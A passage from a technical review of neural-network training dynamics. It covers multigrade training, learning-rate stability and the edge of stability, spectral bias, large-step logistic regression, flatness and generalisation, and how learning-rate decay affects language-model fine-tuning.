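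Some of the gain came from the training pixels, which the full pictures include. On a picture of a cat, the fourth grade raised accuracy by 3.5 dB on the training pixels and 0.5 dB on the full picture. Removing the training pixels' share of the error shows that the fourth grade hardly changed accuracy on the unseen pixels. On those pixels, all four grades together beat ordinary training by about 1.5 dB, compared with 2.4 dB on the full picture.

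In the MNIST experiment, the researchers multiplied the digit labels by a factor containing a radial wave, which served as noise. When the wave was as strong as the labels, multigrade training reduced the relative error on clean labels from about 0.11 to 0.08, but its error on the noisy training labels was higher than that of ordinary training (0.35 against 0.31). Multigrade training did better by fitting less of the noise, which is useful but is not evidence that it learns high frequencies more readily in 784 dimensions.

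### Learning rates and curvature

Fang and Xu (2025), in *Computational Advantages of Multi-Grade Deep Learning*, turned to stability. They consider full-batch gradient descent on a network with a smooth activation, and assume that the weights stay within a bounded region. Let α be the largest norm of the Hessian anywhere in that region, where the norm is the size of the eigenvalue furthest from zero. If

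η < 2/α

then the loss converges and the gradient tends to zero. The same theorem applies to each multigrade block, with that block's own constant αₗ in place of α. Fang and Xu argue that αₗ is much smaller than α because a shallow block has fewer weights and its gradient multiplies fewer matrices together.

A network with one weight in each of three layers and a loss of ½(w₁w₂w₃ − 5)² illustrates the argument. At the minimum where all three weights are equal, the sharpness is 25.6 and the largest stable learning rate is 0.078 if every weight is trainable. Freezing two of the weights reduces the sharpness to 8.5 and raises the largest stable learning rate to 0.23.

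Freezing weights cannot raise the sharpness at a given point, because the Hessian for the remaining weights is part of the full Hessian. This does not prove that αₗ is smaller than α, since a multigrade block has its own output layer and is not just a part of the ordinary network it replaces. The block's curvature also depends on its inputs, the frozen features. Doubling them roughly quadruples the curvature for the weights that multiply them, and the algorithm does not limit the size of the features.

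The experiments support the argument better than the theorem does. Fang and Xu trained small ReLU networks on sums of sine waves for a million passes at many learning rates. With frequencies up to 10, ordinary training reached a loss below 0.001 at learning rates from 0.03 to 0.08, while multigrade training did so at rates from 0.01 to 0.3. With frequencies up to 30, ordinary training had trouble converging at learning rates above 0.006, while multigrade training kept the loss below 0.01 at rates from 0.08 to 0.3.

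Tripling the target's highest frequency thus lowered the largest useful learning rate by more than a factor of ten for ordinary training, but did not change it for multigrade training. This is unusually direct evidence that a target's frequencies affect which learning rates work, although the two tasks used different standards of success. The result also agrees with the linear model of Yoo and colleagues, in which targets along slow modes lead to sharper minima.

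### The eigenvalue test

To find out why ordinary training oscillated, Fang and Xu tracked the eigenvalues of I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian. These eigenvalues are the factors 1 − ηλ from the quadratic calculation, so a value of −1 marks the stability threshold and a value above 1 means negative curvature.

With frequencies up to 30, all of the ordinary network's eigenvalues stayed between −1 and 1 for 200,000 passes. The smallest then reached −1 and the loss began to oscillate strongly, which is progressive sharpening followed by the edge of stability. Under multigrade training, nearly all of the smallest eigenvalues stayed between −1 and 1, the loss fell steadily, and the final fit was much better. With frequencies up to 10, the ordinary network's smallest eigenvalue was well below −1 and its loss oscillated, but the two methods reached similar accuracy.

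In image tests with small networks, all the eigenvalues under multigrade training stayed between −1 and 1, while the smallest eigenvalues under ordinary training approached −1. On a resolution chart, the learning rate was 0.02 for ordinary training and 0.2 for multigrade training. The ordinary network's sharpness therefore came close to 100, while the sharpness of the multigrade blocks stayed below 10.

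Multi-scale networks also had eigenvalues near or below −1 and an oscillating loss, but the tested version was small and used ReLUs. Fang and Xu acknowledge that these networks might be more stable if they were larger and used activations that are zero outside a short interval, as Liu and colleagues recommend.

The eigenvalues are good evidence that the blocks have lower sharpness, but they do not prove convergence. The theorem behind the test requires every eigenvalue to be strictly between −1 and 1 throughout the region. In the curve experiments, the largest eigenvalues were slightly above 1 even under multigrade training. A ReLU network also cannot meet the condition at a minimum, because doubling the weights into a unit and halving those out of it leaves the output unchanged. The loss is therefore flat in that direction, and the corresponding eigenvalue is exactly 1.

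Multigrade training does not always avoid oscillation. In larger image-fitting experiments, where it gained between 0.4 and 3.9 dB, the loss oscillated in the early grades on several pictures and settled later. It may have settled partly because each grade leaves smaller errors for the next one to fit. In the two-layer model of Yoo and colleagues, making the labels ten times smaller makes the final sharpness ten times smaller.

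Multigrade training's advantage in removing noise from pictures shrank as the noise increased, from 3.6 dB at the lowest noise level to 0.9 dB at the highest, averaged over three pictures.

### Image restoration with sine networks

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MG-SpaIR*, tested the stability argument on a SIREN, a network with sine activations. Sine is smooth, so it meets the convergence theorem's assumption about the activation, unlike the ReLU used in other experiments. They trained the networks to remove noise from a single image. The ordinary network had four hidden layers, and the multigrade version had four split among three grades.

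In a sweep of learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, the ordinary network did best at 5 × 10⁻⁶. The multigrade version did best at 2 × 10⁻⁵, four times higher, where the ordinary network diverged. The multigrade version also had a consistently smaller Hessian norm, which links its stability to lower curvature more directly than the accuracy results do. The sweep covered only one denoising task, so the factor of four may not hold for other tasks.

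In separate comparisons, multigrade training improved denoising by 1.7 dB and deblurring by 1.0 dB. It used 5.6 gigabytes of graphics memory instead of 8.0, because it updates only one block at a time. Adding shortcuts around the layers of an ordinary SIREN made the result worse.

### A proof that the error can vanish

In January 2026, Zhang and colleagues proved that multigrade networks can approximate any continuous function on a d-dimensional cube, with a maximum error that tends to zero as grades are added. Adding a grade never increases the error at any point of the cube, and no layer needs more than 5d + 1 units, however many grades there are.

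The proof constructs the weights directly. It finds the places where the error is close to its maximum, covers them with small cubes, and uses ReLU blocks to subtract a low bump over each cube. With d inputs, up to 2ᵈ bumps can overlap at one point, so their height must be less than 1/(1 + 2ᵈ) of the maximum error to avoid overshooting. Each round lowers the maximum error by that fraction. A tenfold reduction takes at least six rounds with one input and about 2,360 with ten, and each round may need many grades.

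This result shows that freezing blocks and fixing the width need not leave any error behind, but training may never find the weights in the construction. Zhang and colleagues state that it is not a convergence theorem for gradient descent or Adam.

Fang and Xu note that if a grade has one hidden ReLU layer and its loss penalizes large weights, training it has an equivalent convex problem, given enough hidden units. A convex problem has no poor local minima. However, their experiments applied gradient methods to the original nonconvex problem, and finding the best solution for each grade in turn may not necessarily produce the best complete network.

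### Multi-stage networks

In Wang and Lai's multi-stage method, each new network also learns the error left by the earlier ones, with the aim of solving differential equations to very high precision. Each new network takes the original position as input, rather than the frozen features that a multigrade block receives. Wang and Lai divide the remaining error by its typical size and scale the new network's input to match the error's main frequency.

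The division matters because a new network's initial output is often around 1, far larger than an error of 0.001. Scaling the input addresses spectral bias as a multi-scale network does, except that the scale comes from the error itself. With these adjustments, the method can bring errors close to the limit of double-precision arithmetic.

The two approaches get high frequencies from different sources. A multi-stage network needs a good estimate of the error's frequency, which may be hard to obtain if the error contains many frequencies at once. A multigrade network does not need this estimate but depends on the features it inherits.

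### The cost of freezing

Later blocks cannot recover information that a frozen block has discarded. Suppose the first block has a single hidden unit that computes ReLU(x). Every negative input then gives the feature 0, so all later blocks must treat negative inputs alike. Wide blocks are unlikely to lose so much, but they can still map different inputs to nearly the same features, and later blocks would then need large weights to tell those inputs apart. A last round of end-to-end training could repair the frozen blocks by adjusting them in response to errors in the final output, but it would bring back the sharpness of the full network.

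The convergence theorem requires η < 2/α, which keeps training below the stability threshold. Ordinary networks usually train at the edge and can learn much faster there, so a learning rate that violates the condition is not necessarily bad. Users also cannot calculate α before training, because it depends on the path training takes. Fang and Xu acknowledge that their theory does not cover SGD or Adam.

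Multigrade training still involves choosing learning rates. *The Adaptive Solution of High-Frequency Helmholtz Equations via Multi-Grade Deep Learning* (2026) applies the method to wave equations and trains each grade in a separate Adam run, with a learning rate that falls exponentially from a chosen maximum to a chosen minimum. The user also has to choose the depth of each block and when to stop training it.

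Yuesheng Xu wrote or co-wrote all the multigrade papers above, most of which concern curves, single pictures or small sets of digits. They mainly compare multigrade training with ordinary training of similar networks. A harder test would compare it with an ordinary network that uses well-tuned Fourier features and a strong preconditioner such as SOAP, since these address the same slow modes without freezing any weights.

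## When the two effects help

A network with more weights than training examples can usually fit the examples with many functions, and spectral bias favours the smooth ones. Steps large enough to make the loss oscillate can also help by shortening training or changing what the network learns.

### Smooth targets

Suppose a network has to learn a function from its values at 32 evenly spaced points on a circle. At those points, a sine wave with 3 cycles has the same values as one with 35 cycles and as the negative of one with 29 cycles. All three waves fit the same data equally well, so the training method determines which one the network learns.

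If the kernel stays fixed and its eigenvalues are proportional to 1/k², gradient descent from a zero output divides the amplitude among the frequencies that match at the training points, in proportion to their eigenvalues. Frequency 3 gets 97 per cent of the amplitude whether the true function has frequency 3 or 29. If it has frequency 3, the fit is nearly correct between the training points as well. If it has frequency 29, the mean squared error is almost twice that of a flat line at zero.

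In their 2019 paper on the frequency principle, Xu and colleagues used networks' preference for low frequencies to explain why networks generalise well on most real data sets but badly on the parity function. Parity takes a list of numbers, each 1 or −1, and returns their product. Changing any one number flips the answer, so a smooth fit that relies on an input's nearest neighbours gets it wrong.

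The argument works best for smooth targets with few or noisy examples. With plenty of clean examples, the data rule out the wrong frequencies, and spectral bias mainly slows training. Its protection against noise is also temporary, since networks in the label-noise experiments eventually fitted the noise. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) cites growing evidence that overfitting noisy data harms ReLU networks. Smoothness therefore only partly explains why large networks generalise.

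### Faster logistic regression

The clearest proof that oscillation can save time comes from logistic regression, which trains a linear classifier with the loss

L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ln(1 + exp(−yᵢ xᵢ · w))

where each label yᵢ is 1 or −1. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss*, assume that no input is longer than 1 and that a flat boundary through the origin separates the two classes with a margin of at least γ. Under these conditions, full-batch gradient descent converges at any constant learning rate η, however large.

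With a large step size η, the loss at first oscillates for a number of steps proportional to η or the number of examples n, whichever is larger. Once the loss is at most 1/η, it falls at every step, and after t more steps it is at most about 1/(γ²ηt), ignoring logarithmic factors. The oscillation cannot return because the curvature of this loss never exceeds the loss, so a loss of at most 1/η keeps the curvature at or below half the stability threshold.

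A larger learning rate thus lengthens the oscillation but speeds up training afterward. For a run of T steps, a rate of γ²T/120 balances the two effects, and the final loss is at most of order 1/T², again ignoring logarithms. Wu and his co-authors also constructed a data set of two examples on which the final loss is at least of order 1/T for any constant rate at which the loss never rises. Taking ten times as many steps then reduces the loss about a hundredfold with oscillation, compared with about tenfold without it.

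The guarantee requires the number of steps, T, to be at least 120n/γ², which is 12 million for n = 1,000 examples and a margin γ of 0.1. The researchers suspect that the dependence on n is too pessimistic. On 1,000 MNIST images of zeros and eights, they tried learning rates 4, 16 and 64 times as high as one at which the loss fell steadily. Higher rates led to a lower loss once it had settled.

Wu, Wang and Fazel (2025), in *Theoretical Insights on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, a conference tutorial, review two later extensions:

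- If each step is also divided by roughly the current loss, 1/γ² steps are enough to make the loss of the averaged weights as small as desired, given a large enough η. No method that only combines gradients can guarantee correct classification in fewer steps, up to a constant factor.
- With a weak penalty on large weights, large steps reduce the number of steps from order κ to order √κ, where κ is the condition number. For κ = 10,000, that is a hundredfold reduction.

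Nesterov momentum achieves the 1/T² and √κ rates without such large steps, so oscillation is one of several ways to speed up training. Oscillation also cannot help on a quadratic loss, such as squared error in linear regression. The 2024 theory does not explain progressive sharpening, because it defines instability by a rising loss and does not track the sharpness as it rises towards 2/η.

### Self-stabilisation with a convergence rate

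The proof for logistic regression gives a rate without identifying what stops the oscillation, whereas the original theory of self-stabilisation identifies the feedback but gives no rate. Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent*, combine the two. Their introductory example is

L(x, y) = e^(−x) y²

The floor of this valley is the line y = 0, where the sharpness is 2e^(−x), so the valley gets flatter as x grows. Gradient descent gives

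x ← x + ηe^(−x)y²

y ← (1 − 2ηe^(−x))y

At a learning rate of 10, the valley is too sharp for stability when x is below ln 10, or about 2.3. From x = 2 and y = 0.5, the first step moves y to −0.85 and raises the loss from 0.034 to 0.070. But it also moves x to 2.34, just past the threshold, and two steps later the loss has fallen to 0.00004.

Their theorem covers losses with a similar valley whose curvature decays exponentially along its length. During the unstable phase, the weights move along the valley a distance at least proportional to the number of steps, and the sharpness falls exponentially, so the phase must end. After that, the sharpness falls at least as fast as 1/t. If the sideways directions have comparable curvature, the oscillation stops growing, then shrinks by a constant factor per step, and finally decays as a power of t.

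Tarmoun and colleagues verified these conditions for logistic and cross-entropy losses only on symmetric, separable data. In the two-class case, every example has a mirror image with the opposite label. The learning rate must be high enough to cause oscillation but low enough to keep the weights near the valley floor. The 2024 result does not have this restriction.

Large steps can also have a drawback in logistic regression. With small steps, the weights gradually turn towards the max-margin direction, which leaves the widest gap between the boundary and the nearest examples. If those examples do not cover all the directions perpendicular to it, large steps can enlarge an error that later training hardly reduces. In a three-dimensional test, higher learning rates left the weights further from the max-margin direction, though the loss did not reflect this difference.

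### Neurons that need a large step

Large steps can also determine which features a network learns. In *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"*, Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues (2022) studied inputs of d numbers. One randomly chosen position holds a signal of 3 or −3 plus noise, and the others hold only noise. The label is the sign of the signal. Their network passes each number through ReLU(x + b) and ReLU(−x + b), with a shared bias b that starts at zero. A negative bias filters out small values, which are mostly noise. Ahn and colleagues call a unit with such a bias a threshold neuron.

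With d = 200, small learning rates hardly changed the bias, while larger ones made it negative and raised the test accuracy. The learning rate times the number of steps was the same in every run, so the runs with small rates did not fail simply because they had covered less of the gradient-flow path.

A simplified model of early training predicts where the change occurs. Its loss depends on A · g(b), where A is d times the sum of the two output weights and g(b) is the average of ReLU(z + b) over standard normal noise z. At b = 0, g² is 1/2π. The loss has a curvature of ¼ at its minimum, and A moves with an effective learning rate of 2d²η. Training along A is therefore stable if

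2d²η · ¼ · (1/2π) < 2, or η < 8π/d²

For d = 200, the limit is 0.00063. Above it, A oscillates, and the oscillation pushes b down, because a lower b reduces g(b) and therefore the curvature. At twice the limit, b has to fall to about −0.26 before training can settle, and at four times the limit, it has to fall to about −0.5.

Ahn and colleagues proved that in this model the final bias is at most of order 1/d² in size below the limit but stays clearly negative above it. The proof does not cover ordinary networks, but they saw the same combination of an oscillating loss and falling biases in a larger two-layer network and in ResNet-18, an image classifier, trained on two classes of CIFAR-10. This is good evidence that the edge of stability can improve what a network learns, at least when the task rewards ignoring small inputs.

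### Flat solutions and new data

A broader claim is that higher learning rates improve generalisation. Gradient descent with learning rate η cannot settle at a minimum with sharpness above 2/η, so raising η limits it to flatter minima. This should help if flat minima generalise better.

Some models support this. In matrix sensing, a two-layer linear network has to recover a d × d matrix of rank r from random measurements. The 2025 tutorial by Wu and colleagues describes a proof that, given a constant times rd measurements, the flattest exact fit recovers the true matrix with high probability. The proof measures flatness by the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues instead of the largest one, and does not show that gradient descent finds the flattest fit.

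For two-layer ReLU networks with squared loss, Liang and colleagues connect sharpness to the shape of the learned function. Unit j bends the function along a line or plane at distance |tⱼ| from the origin, and aⱼ is the size of the bend. If the sharpness is at most 2/η, then

Σⱼ |aⱼ| g(tⱼ) ≤ 1/η − ½ + (R + 1)√(2L)

where R is the largest input length, L is the training loss, and g weights each bend according to where the data lie. Raising η from 0.01 to 0.5 reduces the first two terms on the right from 99.5 to 1.5, so the function must have fewer or smaller bends.

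This limit works well for functions of one variable. In a demonstration from the tutorial, a network with 1,000 hidden units and no regularisation fitted 30 noisy points, and larger steps gave simpler curves with fewer straight pieces. For functions whose slope has limited total variation, the squared error away from the ends of the data falls nearly as n^(−4/5) at the best step size. Kernel ridge regression, which uses a fixed kernel, cannot do better than n^(−3/4) on this class, so spectral bias under a fixed kernel cannot explain all of the network's accuracy.

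The limit becomes much weaker with more inputs. For data spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball of radius 1, Liang and colleagues use

g(t) = (1 − |t|)^(d+2)

With ten inputs, a unit that bends the function halfway between the centre of the ball and its surface has a weight of 1/4,096 in the sum. It can therefore be 4,096 times as strong as a unit at the centre and contribute the same amount. It can also be active on only about 4 per cent of the data. A ball in many dimensions can hold very many such units, each fitting a few examples. The researchers call this neural shattering.

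They proved that the gap between training and test error still vanishes as the number of examples n grows, but in the worst case no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)), where d is the number of inputs. At that rate, reducing the gap tenfold takes 100 times as many examples with three inputs and over 300,000 times as many with ten. For networks that minimise a loss with weight decay, the known upper bound on the gap is n^(−1/4) in any dimension, so 10,000 times as many examples are enough for the same reduction.

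In an experiment with ten inputs and 512 noisy examples, training at the edge of stability with η = 0.9 left each unit active on at most 10 per cent of the data. The mean squared error was 1.105, about the size of the noise, compared with 0.055 for a run with weight decay. The second run also used a much lower learning rate, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of weight decay. The theory covers only two-layer networks and evenly spread data, but it shows that a sharpness limit alone cannot guarantee good generalisation.

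The benefit may also depend on which examples dominate the sharpest direction. In branching experiments by Kwag and colleagues, staying at the edge made a cat-and-dog classifier more resistant to adversarial changes when images near the class boundary dominated that direction. When artificial outliers dominated it, leaving the edge made the classifier more resistant. This could explain why studies of flatness disagree, although each of these two results comes from a single random seed.

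At the edge of stability, an optimiser may keep moving within a bounded and possibly fractal set of weights. In *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) therefore argue that the flatness of any single solution is the wrong quantity to study. They bound the worst generalisation gap in the set using its "sharpness dimension", which depends on how strongly a training step stretches or shrinks small differences in the weights in every direction, not just the sharpest.

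The idea comes from the Lyapunov dimension of chaotic systems. Suppose each step stretches differences by 5 per cent in one direction and shrinks them by 1 per cent in all the others. It takes nearly five shrinking directions to cancel the stretching, so the classical formula gives a dimension of about 5.9, even for a network with a million weights. If the other directions shrink by only 0.01 per cent, the dimension is about 490. Directions with almost no curvature are common in large networks and barely shrink, so they could weaken such a bound considerably.

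Tuci and colleagues report that experiments on fully connected networks and Transformers, including GPT-2, support their theory. The theory offers a reason why chaotic training need not generalise badly. It gives no reason to prefer chaotic training, though, because stable training can end at a single point, which has dimension zero.

### Learning-rate decay and fine-tuning

A high learning rate early in training may help a language model later. Developers usually lower the rate during pre-training, then fine-tune the model on examples of the behaviour they want. In 2025, Springer and colleagues reported that longer pre-training can produce a better base model but a worse fine-tuned one, an effect they call catastrophic overtraining. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute much of this effect to lowering the learning rate.

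They first fine-tuned four models with about 1 billion parameters each on a set of conversations. At the same fine-tuning loss, models trained at higher learning rates did worse on six tests of general ability, and their internal representations had changed more. As a single training step was lengthened, the change in representations grew roughly in proportion to the step's length, but the fall in loss levelled off.

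On a parabola with curvature a, a step at learning rate η moves the weight 1/(1 − ηa/2) times as far as very small steps would for the same reduction in loss. This factor is 1.1 when ηa = 0.2 and 4 when ηa = 1.5. It depends on the product ηa, so higher curvature at the start of fine-tuning increases the extra movement just as a higher learning rate does.

Rofin and colleagues then estimated sharpness in saved checkpoints of five language models by adding random noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. In Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, which trained at a constant learning rate before a final decay, the estimate stayed flat during the constant phase and rose steeply during the decay. SmolLM3 checkpoints from after the decay began also forgot much more during fine-tuning than earlier ones.

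This timing is fairly strong evidence, but the researchers acknowledge that they cannot claim causality. The decay changes more than sharpness, and random noise measures curvature averaged over many directions instead of the largest eigenvalue. Most of the models had between 1 and 3 billion parameters, and the study did not measure how well the fine-tuned models did on new conversations. The researchers advise using the lowest fine-tuning rate that still gives good results on the new task, and limiting sharpness during pre-training, for example by shortening the decay.

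### Costs and benefits by task

In the table, "large steps" means a learning rate high enough to make training oscillate.

| Task | Effect | Accuracy or time |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth function with few or noisy examples | Spectral bias | Improves accuracy if training stops before the network fits the noise |
| Smooth function with many clean examples | Spectral bias | Little cost |
| Photograph or differential equation with fine detail | Spectral bias | Costs time, and accuracy if training ends too soon |
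| Parity and similar rules | Spectral bias | Costs accuracy on unseen inputs |
| Logistic regression on separable classes | Large steps | Save time, but can leave a less balanced boundary |
| Weak noise around a strong, sparse signal | Large steps | Can improve accuracy by producing threshold neurons |
| Standard image classifier, full-batch training | Large steps | Save time compared with staying below the stability threshold |
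| Linear regression with squared error | Large steps | Make training diverge |
| Noisy regression with many inputs and no weight decay | Large steps | Do not reliably prevent overfitting |
| Fine-tuning a language model | High learning rate | Costs general ability at the same fine-tuning loss |
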